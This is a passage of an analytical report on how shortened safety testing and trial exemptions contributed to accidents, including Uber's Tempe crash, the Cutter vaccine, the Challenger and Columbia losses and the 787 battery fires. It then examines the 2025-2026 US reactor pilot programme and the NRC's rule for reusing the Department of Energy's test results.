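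Uber could have anticipated that the operator would stop paying attention. People are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had made recording easier and Uber could then run more cars. The tablet probably did make recording easier, but having a second person in the car would also have made it awkward for the operator to watch television.

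Uber also filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, usually only after a report of misconduct. In the ten months or so to February 2018, it still caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and fired half of them. Others probably broke the ban without being caught.

The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also responsible for safety. The second operator and Volvo's braking each provided some protection if the other was missing, but the division removed the operator and disabled the braking. A safety manager might have considered the two decisions together.

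Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, roughly 560,000 miles, which was too little to establish that their fatality rate was low. By the rule of three, even that distance without a death would be compatible with a fatality rate nearly 500 times that of American drivers. The cars also had a human behind the wheel and, for most of the programme, a second one beside them, so the record could not show how the software would perform without an attentive operator.

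After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, set up an independent safety department and fitted cameras that warn an operator who looks away. It removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

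### What the four pilots have in common

| Pilot | Work left out | Reason for going ahead | Warning | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R101 | Full-speed and rough-weather trials after enlargement | The minister's travel dates | Inspector's letter about the gasbags | 48 of 54 on board |
| Gangneung | Oxygen detection and removal, control of static | Target for running hours | Excess oxygen, reportedly measured | 2 people at the site |
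| Titan | Independent classification, proof of durability | Faster innovation | Cracking noises and strain data | All 5 on board |
| Uber | Backup braking, second operator, safety department | Fewer false alarms, more test cars | 18 operators caught using phones | 1 pedestrian |

A fixed date or target explains only some of this. It clearly mattered for R101 and apparently for Gangneung, while Titan had a short summer season in the North Atlantic and customers waiting. The NTSB does not mention any deadline in Tempe, where Uber wanted more cars on the road. Stopping would have set all the developers back immediately and visibly, while going on without the missing evidence did them no harm until the accident.

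OceanGate and Uber also relied on their vehicles' experimental status. OceanGate treated it as a reason to do without outside approval, and Uber accepted a car that could not reliably handle emergencies because it was still under development. The NTSB concluded instead that an unfinished system needs more layers of protection during testing, because its developers expect it to fail. Uber had removed several. R101 fits this pattern less well, because the Air Ministry did certify it, declaring in the certificate that the trial stage was complete when it was not.

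Developers sometimes risk their own lives as well as other people's. In Tempe the victim had no part in the experiment, and at Gangneung visitors and neighbours bore the danger, but Thomson and Rush died in the vehicles they had trusted. Their willingness to go on board showed that they were sincere and may have reassured the others, but it was not evidence that the vehicles were safe. OceanGate's customers signed waivers that mentioned death and the vessel's experimental status. However, they could not assess the strain readings after Dive 80, which the company itself had misunderstood, so their consent covered less than the waivers suggested.

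An independent authority was the most plainly missing of the five parts of a sound gate. R101 had the most elaborate official checks of the four cases, with a resident inspector and a certificate, but they failed because the ministry that owned the airship also decided whether it could fly. The inspector could object but could not stop the flight. Lochridge was in a similar position at OceanGate. Uber had nobody whose main job was to object, and no outside official reviewed its plan either, because Arizona required no application for this kind of test.

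Four disasters cannot show how often shortened safety work leads to harm, because other developers have surely skipped similar tests without an accident, and nobody investigated those cases. Delay can also lead to deaths if the technology turns out to be safer than what it replaces. The NTSB told the Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018 and that automation could significantly reduce the number.

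This is the best argument for testing quickly, but it does little to justify what these developers left out. An oxygen remover or a second operator would have cost a small part of what the projects were spending, and a few more weeks of trials would mainly have disrupted a minister's schedule. Proving Titan's hull would have been much more expensive, possibly more than OceanGate could afford, in which case it should not have carried passengers. The shortcuts also didn't save time for long. Before the crash, Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe and ran them at up to 45 miles an hour. Twenty months later it was testing on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters.

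## What happened when a trial's good record was carried into full service?

A successful trial can mislead the people who rely on it afterwards. In four cases the good results were real, but people applied them to a different tank at a gas storage plant in Cleveland, to doses of the first polio vaccine that had passed fewer checks, to a Space Shuttle that was new only in name, and to the Boeing 787's batteries in conditions nobody had tried.

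### The fourth tank in Cleveland

Natural gas liquefied at about −160 °C takes up roughly one six-hundredth of the space, so a gas company can store it in mild weather and use it when a cold spell raises demand. After a pilot plant in West Virginia, the East Ohio Gas Company opened the first commercial plant of this kind in Cleveland in 1941, with three spherical tanks. The plant ran without incident at first, according to an account quoted in US Deadly Events' *LNG tank explosion and fire, East Ohio Gas Co., Cleveland, OH*.

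The company then built a fourth tank to give local war industries a reserve. It was a cylinder that held about twice as much as each sphere. According to the same account, stainless steel was scarce during the war, so the new tank was made of steel with only 3.5 per cent nickel. Engineers now use such steel only down to about −100 °C, because it can become brittle and crack at lower temperatures.

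On 20 October 1944 the fourth tank failed. The Encyclopedia of Cleveland History's *East Ohio Gas Co. Explosion and Fire* gives its contents as the equivalent of 90 million cubic feet of gas, which is more than a million gallons of liquid. The liquid ran into the streets and storm sewers and caught fire. A presentation from the American standards body ANSI (2010) describes homes exploding as gas entered them from the sewers. The fire destroyed the buildings within 300 feet, and firefighters did not control it until the next day. At least 128 people died.

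The Encyclopedia dates the fourth tank to 1942. If that is right, the three spheres had each run for at most two years when the company built it, or six tank-years in total. By the rule of three, six tank-years without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as one every two tank-years, even for another tank of the same design. The spheres' record was weaker evidence still for a larger tank of a different shape. The cylinder would also have run for about two years without a problem before it failed.

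Two of the spheres survived the fire essentially intact, so the company might have been safer building more of them. The cylinder differed from the spheres in shape, size and, by some accounts, steel, and it is impossible to tell from one failure which difference mattered. The company could have treated the cylinder as a new pilot and built it away from houses, but wartime demand for gas made that unattractive.

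### The Cutter vaccine

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained virus that the manufacturer had killed with formaldehyde. More than 400,000 American children received it in the 1954 field trial, and it protected them without any sign of causing the disease. The government licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955, and mass vaccination began within days.

The vaccine went through fewer checks after licensing than during the trial. For the trial, the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories each tested every batch for live virus, and a manufacturer had to produce a run of consecutive batches that passed. After licensing, the manufacturer tested its own batches, the government reviewed the paperwork and tested only some of them, and the rule about consecutive batches no longer applied. Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company that had not supplied the trial, found live virus in some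 of its batches and discarded them, but it did not have to tell the government.

Manufacturers could measure how fast the formaldehyde was inactivating the virus for only the first two or three days. After that, too little live virus remained to measure in a small sample, so they extrapolated from the earlier measurements to decide how long to continue. A final test on a larger sample was meant to catch any remaining live virus.

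If a batch contains one live virus particle per litre, a laboratory that tests one litre will miss the contamination 37 per cent of the time. If three laboratories each test a litre, all three will miss it 5 per cent of the time. At that concentration, 400,000 doses of one millilitre each would contain about 400 live particles.

By 25 April, reports of polio among vaccinated children were circulating, and Cutter recalled its vaccine two days later. The government's investigation, summarised in TIME's *Cutter Verdict*, found that 79 of the roughly 401,000 children who received Cutter's vaccine developed polio, as did 90 people who had been in contact with vaccinated children. Six of Cutter's 17 batches had produced an abnormally high number of cases. The final toll was about 164 people paralysed and 10 dead, according to DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio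 Vaccine Situation*. *The Cutter Incident* also gives 10 deaths, but counts 40,000 polio cases, of which about 200 left children paralysed.

The trial was large enough to detect this danger. About as many children received the trial vaccine as received Cutter's, so if the trial vaccine had been equally contaminated, about 80 of the vaccinated children would have caught polio, either from the vaccine or by coincidence. The trial gave good evidence about the vaccine it used, but that vaccine came from other manufacturers and had passed stricter checks, so the trial gave almost no evidence about Cutter's.

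The government had a reason to hurry, because polio spread mostly in summer and testing every batch three times would have slowed the supply. But the recall still interrupted the campaign for weeks. The Public Health Service found fault with both the vaccine and its own safety tests, and drastically revised the tests. It had also begun mass vaccination without a dedicated system for detecting harm. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall report that the Surgeon General created the national polio surveillance programme on 28 April, the day after the recall.

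### The Space Shuttle becomes "operational"

NASA tested the Shuttle's main parts separately on the ground and relied on calculations to certify the whole vehicle. Unlike earlier American spacecraft, the Shuttle had no uncrewed test flight in orbit. Two astronauts flew the first mission in April 1981. When the fourth mission ended on 4 July 1982, President Reagan announced that the Shuttle would be "fully operational" from its next flight.

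The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives two reasons for the early announcement. NASA wanted approval for a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle counted as developmental, and Europe's new Ariane rocket was competing for commercial satellites. Neither reason concerned safety. Four flights were also far too few to establish much, since a vehicle with an even chance of being destroyed on each flight would still complete four in a row one time in 16.

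The Shuttle was the same after the announcement, but NASA used it differently. It carried commercial satellites, two members of Congress and, in January 1986, a schoolteacher. The crews no longer had ejector seats. NASA had once expected to prepare a returned Shuttle for its next flight in 10 working days. By the end of 1985 this took an average of 67 days, yet NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year. On 28 January 1986 *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the Shuttle's 25th mission, killing all seven people on board.

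The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that NASA's managers and engineers disagreed enormously about the risk. The table sets their figures beside others that Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) collected in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. The estimate from just after the accident comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

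| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA's working engineers | About 1 in 100 |
| Two early risk analyses | 1 in 35, and between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| A limited analysis in 1985 | 1 in 131 |
| A study just after *Challenger* | 1 in 78 |
| NASA's later estimate for the first flight | 1 in 12 |
| Actual record, 1981 to 2011 | 2 losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68 |

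If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. The engineers' figure fits the record well.

The figure of 1 in 12 comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which applied what NASA had learned in 30 years to the vehicle as it was in 1981. It also indicated that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The figure is uncertain and may be too high. A vehicle with that risk would complete its first 24 flights only about one time in eight, so either NASA was lucky or the Shuttle was somewhat safer than the model estimated.

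### Normalization of deviance

The fault that destroyed *Challenger* had been visible for years. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. On several flights hot gas had eroded the rings or blown past them, which the designers had not intended to happen. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for how NASA came to accept this. Engineers see something outside the design's expected behaviour, analyse it and judge the next flight to be an acceptable risk. The flight returns safely, which appears to confirm their judgment. They then treat the deviation as normal, and compare the next, slightly worse one with it instead of with the original design. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and Vaughan found that NASA's staff had mostly followed the rules.

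Feynman describes how this reasoning worked for the O-rings. On one earlier flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring would fail only when cut one radius deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that a bridge has no safety factor if its expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, because the beams were not supposed to crack.

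He found the same drift in the rules for the main engines. At first, NASA let a part run for only half as long as two test samples had run without failure. When turbine blades cracked, it set their limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, the time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. NASA also stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a complete break, so by its definition no engine had failed.

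Vaughan's idea is easy to apply too widely. No complicated machine behaves exactly as its designers expect, and engineers who stopped work at every surprise would never find out which surprises matter. A sensible test is whether they can explain a deviation well enough to predict how bad it could become. NASA had fitted a formula to past O-ring erosion, but some measurements were twice what the formula predicted and others were half, so it gave NASA no basis for assuming that erosion on the next flight would be mild.

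A good record does not always lead to lower standards. Feynman praised the checking of the Shuttle's flight software, where a separate group tried to find faults and treated each one as serious. Early versions still had the start-up fault described above. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because the software had done so well, and Feynman urged NASA to refuse.

NASA redesigned the booster joints after *Challenger*, but in 2003 it lost *Columbia* to a different known problem. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank on many flights and struck the orbiter, the winged part that carries the crew. NASA had come to treat the damage mainly as a maintenance issue. On *Columbia*'s last launch, foam made a hole in the left wing. Hot gas entered the hole during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the estimated risk of losing a crew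 had risen by about 80 per cent in the late 1990s because NASA changed how it applied the foam in order to avoid using Freon.

The board described the Shuttle as a developmental vehicle that had never become routine to fly. Its summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, lists the "mischaracterization of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" among the organisational causes of the accident. Calling the Shuttle operational made it easier for NASA to treat unexplained damage as a normal part of flying.

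### The batteries of the Boeing 787

Boeing had a long list of past engine failures to test the 777 against. It had no such list for the 787's large lithium-ion batteries. In 2004, it expected the 787 to be the first large airliner with these batteries permanently installed. Each aircraft had two batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. The main danger was thermal runaway, an uncontrolled reaction inside a cell that can release smoke or burning liquid.

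On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its battery began to smoke. Nobody died, but aviation authorities grounded the fleet. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours by the second incident, so the observed rate was nearly 400 times the prediction. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two such events in that many hours would have been about one in 70,000.

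Boeing took its prediction from the battery's Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and knew of no failures. If those cells were in use all year round, they accumulated more than 120 million cell-hours annually. But the NTSB found no documented comparison between their working conditions and those on an aircraft, where pressure and temperature change on every flight. The industrial record was weak evidence of how the cells would perform under those stresses.

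Boeing also believed that a failing cell would not set off the cells beside it, largely because of a single development test in November 2006. GS Yuasa drove a nail into one cell of a prototype battery to cause a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke and warmed the cells beside it, but none of them vented. The prototype differed from the final battery, and it was tested at a normal flight temperature, which Boeing put at 10 to 15 °C, although the battery's permitted maximum was 70 °C. Its metal case was not grounded (connected electrically to the aircraft's structure) during the test, but would be in service.

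After the incidents, American and Japanese investigators repeated the nail test under other conditions. The table combines their results with the 2006 test.

| Battery temperature | Case not grounded | Case grounded, as in the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 °C | Did not spread (2006) | No test reported |
| 30 °C | Did not spread | Spread to other cells |
| 70 °C | Spread to other cells | Spread to other cells |

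These are only a few tests, but they suggest that the failure could spread if the battery was either hot or grounded. In GS Yuasa's test, it was neither. None of the later formal qualification tests drove a cell into thermal runaway, so they could not correct the mistake.

A Boeing representative defended the company's testing as state of the art, and pointed out that failures had not spread in any development or qualification test, or when a cell vented accidentally during a 2009 test of the electrical system. The NTSB replied that engineers had not designed the 2009 test to study how a failure spreads. Investigators also thought that a battery fire in 2006 had probably begun with a short circuit inside a cell. Boeing and its suppliers responded to both events mainly by improving protection against faulty charging, the only cause of fire their safety analysis recognised.

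Even the 70 °C limit came from Boeing's older nickel-cadmium batteries, but the 787's cells began to heat themselves at about 62 °C.

The redesigned battery has more insulation between its cells and a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. Boeing designed the enclosure to protect the aircraft even if every cell failed. The aircraft's safety therefore depends much less on a predicted failure rate, which is sensible when there is so little relevant experience with the component.

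### Selection and hindsight

These cases, like the four pilots that ended in accidents, cannot show how often things go wrong. Other rapid expansions, including the Boeing 777's, went well. During the Covid-19 pandemic, vaccine manufacturers overlapped their trial phases and supplied billions of doses within about a year of the first approvals. Some rare side effects appeared only in general use, but the vaccines saved far more people than they harmed.

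Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated how predictable it had been. Before *Challenger*, NASA had one risk analysis that put the chance of a loss at 1 in 35 and another that put it at no more than 1 in 1,000. It was obvious which to believe only after the accident. Feynman's criticism of the main engines, whose turbine blades cracked, seemed as serious as his criticism of the O-rings. He counted about 16 serious engine failures in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on test stands. But the main engines never destroyed a Shuttle, so the cracked blades are less well known than the O-rings.

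Records of every launch, successful or not, avoid the bias of studying only disasters. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, report that new rockets have failed much more often in their early flights than risk models predicted. They explain that the models usually describe a rocket after testing and early flights have removed many of its faults. This is good evidence that early predictions tend to be optimistic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of shortening the safety work.

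Benjamin and colleagues come closer to doing so by comparing each rocket family's early failure rate with the part of it that known risks could explain. The early rate was about ten times the explained part for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, about three times for the American Atlas, developed under moderately strong pressure, and about equal to it for Delta. This pattern would be expected if haste leaves faults undiscovered, but there are only three families, and Delta had another advantage. Its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its ten first-year launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

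To measure the effect of shortened assurance, researchers would need a list of projects chosen when they began to expand, before anyone knew their outcomes. For each project, they would record which safety work the developer omitted, how novel the technology was, and how much exposure followed. They could then compare accident rates between similar projects with full and shortened assurance. The projects need to be similar because some developers shorten their tests under pressure, as R101's did, while others shorten them because they have good reason for confidence.

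Such a study would need many projects. Suppose serious accidents follow one expansion in 100 after full assurance and two in 100 after shortened assurance. Researchers would need about 2,300 projects in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were one in ten and two in ten, about 200 in each group would be enough, but few hazardous technologies have had even that many comparable projects.

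Researchers could instead count a more frequent event, such as engine shutdowns in aviation. They could compare shutdowns in the first years of service between aircraft that received early ETOPS approval and those that first had to build up a service record. There would be enough shutdowns to count, but there are few aircraft types to compare, and the comparison would not detect a fault like the one in the 787's batteries.

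## What happens when trials are exempt from the rules for full operation?

Developers sometimes leave out safety work because the law doesn't require it for a trial. Lawmakers have good reasons to require less. A small trial can usually do less harm than routine operation. The ordinary rules also tend to assume a familiar design, so they may require features that a new machine doesn't need and fail to cover dangers specific to it. And if developers needed operating experience to get a licence but couldn't operate without a licence, none could start.

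An exemption can leave people near the trial with too little protection. Even a small project can kill people, as the hydrogen plant at Gangneung did. An exemption can also cause problems years later if a regulator accepts the trial's results as sufficient for full operation, even though the trial met lower standards and tested only part of what matters. American policy on small nuclear reactors since 2025 raises both concerns.

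### The reactor pilot programme

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed several executive orders on nuclear power. Executive Order 14301, the White House's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), directed the Energy Secretary to approve at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories. The goal was for all three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday. Executive Order 14300, the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), directed the NRC, which licenses commercial reactors, to create a faster route to approval for designs that the Department of Energy or the military had already tested.

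The pilot reactors need no NRC licence because the Department of Energy may authorise research reactors under its own control. But under a 1974 law, the NRC must license certain Department reactors meant to demonstrate that a design is suitable for commercial use. Trump's order therefore includes a finding that the pilot reactors are for research and will establish only "fundamental technological viability". Yet the Department describes the programme as a way to "fast-track commercial licensing".

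The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, because research results can be useful in a later application. But a company that needed no licence because its reactor was not a commercial demonstration should not later present it to the NRC as one. Beyond Nuclear's *NRC's "Nuclear Rubberstamp Commission" Rule* goes further, arguing that the executive orders cannot excuse the NRC from the statutes that bind it.

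The Department chose 11 projects from 10 companies in August 2025, and the companies pay for their own reactors. *Expectations for NRC Staff Involvement with Prospective NRC License Applicants* (Groom, 2025), an internal NRC memo, describes how authorisation works. The company and the Department first agree which safety requirements and engineering codes apply. When the design is about half complete, the company submits a preliminary safety analysis. A final analysis then covers the reactor as built, and the Department must approve both. Next, a team reviews the equipment, procedures and staff training. If the team is satisfied, the Department approves startup, and a joint test group runs a series of tests on the reactor, with hold points between them.

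This process has most of the parts of a sound gate, but it lacks an independent authority. The Energy Secretary was in charge of the approvals and also had a public deadline to meet. Each applicant gets a team to speed up its application, and that team reports directly to the Secretary. The Air Ministry combined the same roles when it certified the R101, and the Atomic Energy Commission combined them until Congress broke it up in 1974.

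The NRC cannot make up for this during the trial. According to Groom, its staff may only observe, and only the parts of the process the company invites them to see. They can ask questions and comment on the design, but the Department cannot give them the company's documents without the company's approval.

### The rewritten safety orders

In January 2026 the American broadcaster NPR reported that the Department had rewritten its internal safety and security orders for the programme without publishing the new versions. By NPR's count, the Department had cut about 750 pages, and it had also relaxed the requirements to protect groundwater. The Department replied that removing unnecessary regulation would encourage innovation without jeopardising safety. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group often critical of the nuclear industry, accused the Department of wrecking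 the oversight that had prevented another accident like Three Mile Island.

The number of pages is weak evidence either way, since old orders can be repetitive. The changes in wording matter more, because a company under schedule pressure can set aside a recommendation much more easily than a requirement. The secrecy was also hard to justify, because outside engineers could not check whether the Department had removed only duplication or also protections, and the companies' neighbours did not know which rules applied.

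The Department also reduced public scrutiny in February 2026, when it created an exclusion for advanced reactors from its usual environmental reviews. Beyond Nuclear complains that the exclusion took effect immediately, before states or the public could comment.

Writers at the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that supports nuclear power, have defended building and testing reactors early. The history of reactor safety partly supports them. The Idaho tests of emergency cooling, for example, revealed a problem that nobody had predicted, and it is far better to discover such a problem in one small reactor than in a fleet of large ones. That is a reason to test early, but a company can do so under published rules with firm limits on contamination.

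The looser orders probably made little difference to the public's risk from the first few reactors, which ran at such low power that they produced very little radioactive waste. Low power protects workers less. In 1961 an operator at a small Army reactor in Idaho pulled a control rod out too far while the reactor was shut down. The remote site protected the public, but the resulting burst of power killed all three men there.

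### What a zero-power test shows

The programme met its deadline. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump's Directive* (2026) lists four reactors that reached criticality in time: Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 on 4 June, Valar Atomics' Ward 250 on 18 June, Deployable Energy's Unity on 30 June and Aalo Atomics' Aalo-X on 4 July. Three were at the Idaho National Laboratory site, although Trump had asked for a programme outside the laboratories. The site is large and remote, which was an advantage for safety.

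Commissioning a reactor normally includes an early zero-power test, in which operators bring the core to criticality at a power too low to warm it noticeably. Engineers compare the amount of fuel and the positions of the control devices with their predictions. If these match, the fuel probably has the intended composition, the crew has assembled the core correctly, and the computer model of the neutrons works at that temperature. The test also shows that the crew can start and stop the chain reaction.

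A low-power reactor trial leaves most of the difficult engineering untested. At high power, heat expands the core and changes how readily the fuel absorbs neutrons, and the cooling system has to remove that heat for months without interruption. Radiation and heat gradually damage the fuel and the metal around it. If cooling fails after shutdown, decay heat can still damage or melt the core.

A formula that the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published in 1948 gives a rough estimate of decay heat:

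decay heat = 0.0622 × P × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the reactor's power before shutdown, T is the number of seconds it ran at that power, and t is the number of seconds since shutdown. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical reactor that produces 10 megawatts of heat at full power.

| Operation before shutdown | Decay heat after one hour | Decay heat after one day |
|---|---|---|
| One day at 100 watts | 0.6 watts | 0.1 watts |
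| 60 days at full power | 93,000 watts | 36,000 watts |
| Five years at full power | 107,000 watts | 50,000 watts |

After the 100-watt test, the core would stay cool even without a cooling system. A 60-day run at full power would be a fairly good test of cooling in the first hours after shutdown, because it produces almost as much decay heat as a five-year run. It would be a poor test of the fuel's endurance, since 60 days is about 3 per cent of five years.

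Mark-0's zero-power test ruled out some reasons why the reactor might be unable to operate safely, but it could not show how the reactor would behave when hot. The Department of Energy therefore claims too much when it states that the test "confirmed the reactor would be able to operate safely".

### Which reactors will run at power

Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new microreactor designs that had reached criticality by 22 November. Five came from the Department's pilot programme and its successor, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. The other two were experiments at a government centre in Nevada, one of them a one-fifth-scale version of Westinghouse's eVinci reactor. Westinghouse later repeated its test at 663 °C. Such a test can show how heat affects the chain reaction, but not how the cooling or the fuel would hold up over months at power.

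*Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ward 250 completed its zero-power testing. According to Freedom Bunker, Antares has already dismantled Mark-0 and intends to run its successor, Mark-1, at full electrical output for half of 2027. This sequence is sensible, but most of the evidence about cooling and endurance will come from Mark-1, which doesn't exist yet.

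The fifth private reactor, Oklo's Groves-1 in Texas, went critical at low power on 5 August. Oklo (2026) announced in November that the Department had cleared its last hold point and that it would use Groves-1 for research, equipment tests and training. During one startup, the operators wore eye-tracking glasses so the company could see which displays they looked at and for how long. It is hard to calculate how people will use the controls, and a low-power reactor is a safe place to observe them.

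Radiant's 1-megawatt Kaleidos reactor was going through its readiness review in November. The company plans to raise the reactor's power in five phases, up to the equivalent of 60 days at full power. According to Freedom Bunker, the Department's approval of the Kaleidos safety analysis in late October was the industry's first to cover full-power operation. If so, Last Energy's approval earlier that month did not cover full-power operation, even though the company's Texas pilot uses the full-scale core of its 20-megawatt commercial reactor.

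Other reactors are further behind. Idaho National Laboratory expected its MARVEL reactor to reach criticality in December, in a test without coolant. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reports that Deep Fission's underground reactor received approval of its safety design in August.

Customers are making plans before the full-power results are in. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that in October the Army assessed a preferred location for three Kaleidos reactors at Fort Benning, Georgia, before the first one had gone critical. Choosing a site early does no harm by itself, but each such step makes it more awkward to act on a bad test result.

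### From test results to a commercial licence

In Executive Order 14300, Trump directed that the NRC's review of tested reactor designs "focus solely on risks that may arise from new applications" and not revisit risks that the Department of Energy or the military had already addressed. In *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing*, Camacho (2025) reports that the NRC and the Department signed an agreement on similar terms in October 2025. Some scientists and former regulators warned that the agreement could endanger public health.

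Much depends on what counts as having "addressed" a risk. Suppose the Department approves a 60-day test after finding that the fuel will suffer little damage in that time. It has addressed fuel damage only for those 60 days. If the NRC then treated the question as settled, instead of treating five years of commercial operation as a new application, nobody would examine the fuel damage that could occur after the first 60 days.

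In April 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a rule to carry out the order. Under its existing main regulations, the developer of a novel reactor could show that the safety features would work either by combining analysis, tests and experience or by testing a prototype. In both cases, the evidence had to cover a sufficient range of normal conditions, disturbances and accidents, including operation with a core that had been in use long enough to reach its long-term mix of fresh and used fuel. The proposed rule would also let the applicant refer to an earlier authorisation by the Department or the military, together with successful testing.

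In its explanation of the proposal, the NRC specified no minimum power or running time for that testing. However, the applicant would have to show how the earlier work satisfied NRC regulations and address any change in the design, function, hazards, site or safety assumptions. Applicants using Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, would need evidence that takes account of conditions throughout the plant's life, which a zero-power test alone could not provide.

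The NRC announced the final rule on 22 October (Defense Daily, *NRC Finalizes DoE, Pentagon-Authorized Reactor Regulatory Path*), and it takes effect on 25 November, according to Freedom Bunker. ExecutiveGov reports that the NRC received 136 comments and, in response, added examples of acceptable information and clarified that applicants must still meet every existing requirement. Applicants must also identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety.

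Opponents of the rule included the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commenters worried that the public might be unable to scrutinize classified military data, and that the Department of Energy and the military accept different levels of risk and have different containment standards. The NRC replied that "nothing in this rule allows the NRC to forego an independent review".

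On 23 November the NRC published voluntary guidance on using the new route. It covers which NRC requirements apply and how an applicant might use earlier work to meet them. Beveridge & Diamond's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the April draft, notes that the NRC expected to allow the approach for whole reactor designs or major parts of them.

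### Which gaps the rule closes

The final rule is better than a literal reading of "solely" would have been. On paper, it addresses the most obvious reason a pilot's evidence may not apply to the commercial plant, which is a difference in design or location. It also keeps the legal standard unchanged, and the NRC still makes the decision.

The promise of independence is harder to assess, because it can mean only that the NRC makes its own decision or that it also does its own checking. The NRC expects not to repeat the Department's technical reviews where they cover the same issues. Jeremy Bowen, the head of its advanced reactor office, said in an NRC press release that the agency would "build on that work, not repeat it".

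Reusing measurements is reasonable, since the Department's supervision of a test doesn't make a temperature reading less accurate. But it would be much riskier to reuse the Department's conclusion that the reactor is safe, because the Department reached it under its own rewritten orders and a deadline. The Breakthrough Institute's *Shared Data, Independent Review* similarly supports wider use of test data but asks the NRC to keep its safety review independent. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which also supports the rule's aim, warned that "efficiency alone is not sufficient".

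The duty to identify differences also has a weakness, because the applicant can list only the differences it notices. Under a similar duty, Boeing might still not have listed the ungrounded battery case in its 787 test, because nobody seems to have realised at the time that grounding mattered.

Full deployment also differs from a pilot in the number of reactors. A hundred commercial reactors would together exceed the operating time of a 60-day pilot in less than 15 hours. By the rule of three, 60 days without a serious failure is compatible with a failure rate as high as one every 20 days of operation, so the pilot provides almost no direct evidence of how rare accidents will be. The duty to identify differences may never cover this problem, because selling more copies doesn't change the design, site or hazards of any one reactor. The NRC would have to rely on analysis, and could reasonably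 require the first commercial units to stop for fuel inspections once they had run for longer than the pilot.

All of this requires reviewers with enough time and experience to question an application, and the NRC is losing some of them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". FedScoop reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) counts more than 25 sets of new rules that the agency is writing at once. One proposal is 553 pages long, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The Vanguard USA reports that the NRC also narrowed the role of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in November. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff fell behind their caseload in the same way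 in the late 1960s.

The reviewers will also have less time. Trump's order sets a maximum of 18 months for a decision on a new reactor. The NRC took almost 42 months to review the design of NuScale's small reactor. The order enforces the limit by capping the hourly fees the NRC can charge, so a review that takes longer because someone has found a problem could cost the agency money.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says the new route is "not a shortcut". His claim has some merit, because the NRC reviewed NuScale's design before anyone had built one, and a reactor that has run at full power for months would give reviewers evidence they lacked then. If most applicants provide such evidence, licensing could become faster and better informed. A company with only a zero-power test and the Department's approval would provide much less evidence, and the rule leaves it to reviewers to require more.

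### Exemptions in other fields

Other laws ask less of trials too, but they differ in what they require in return.

| Trial | What the law relaxes | What it still requires | When ordinary rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
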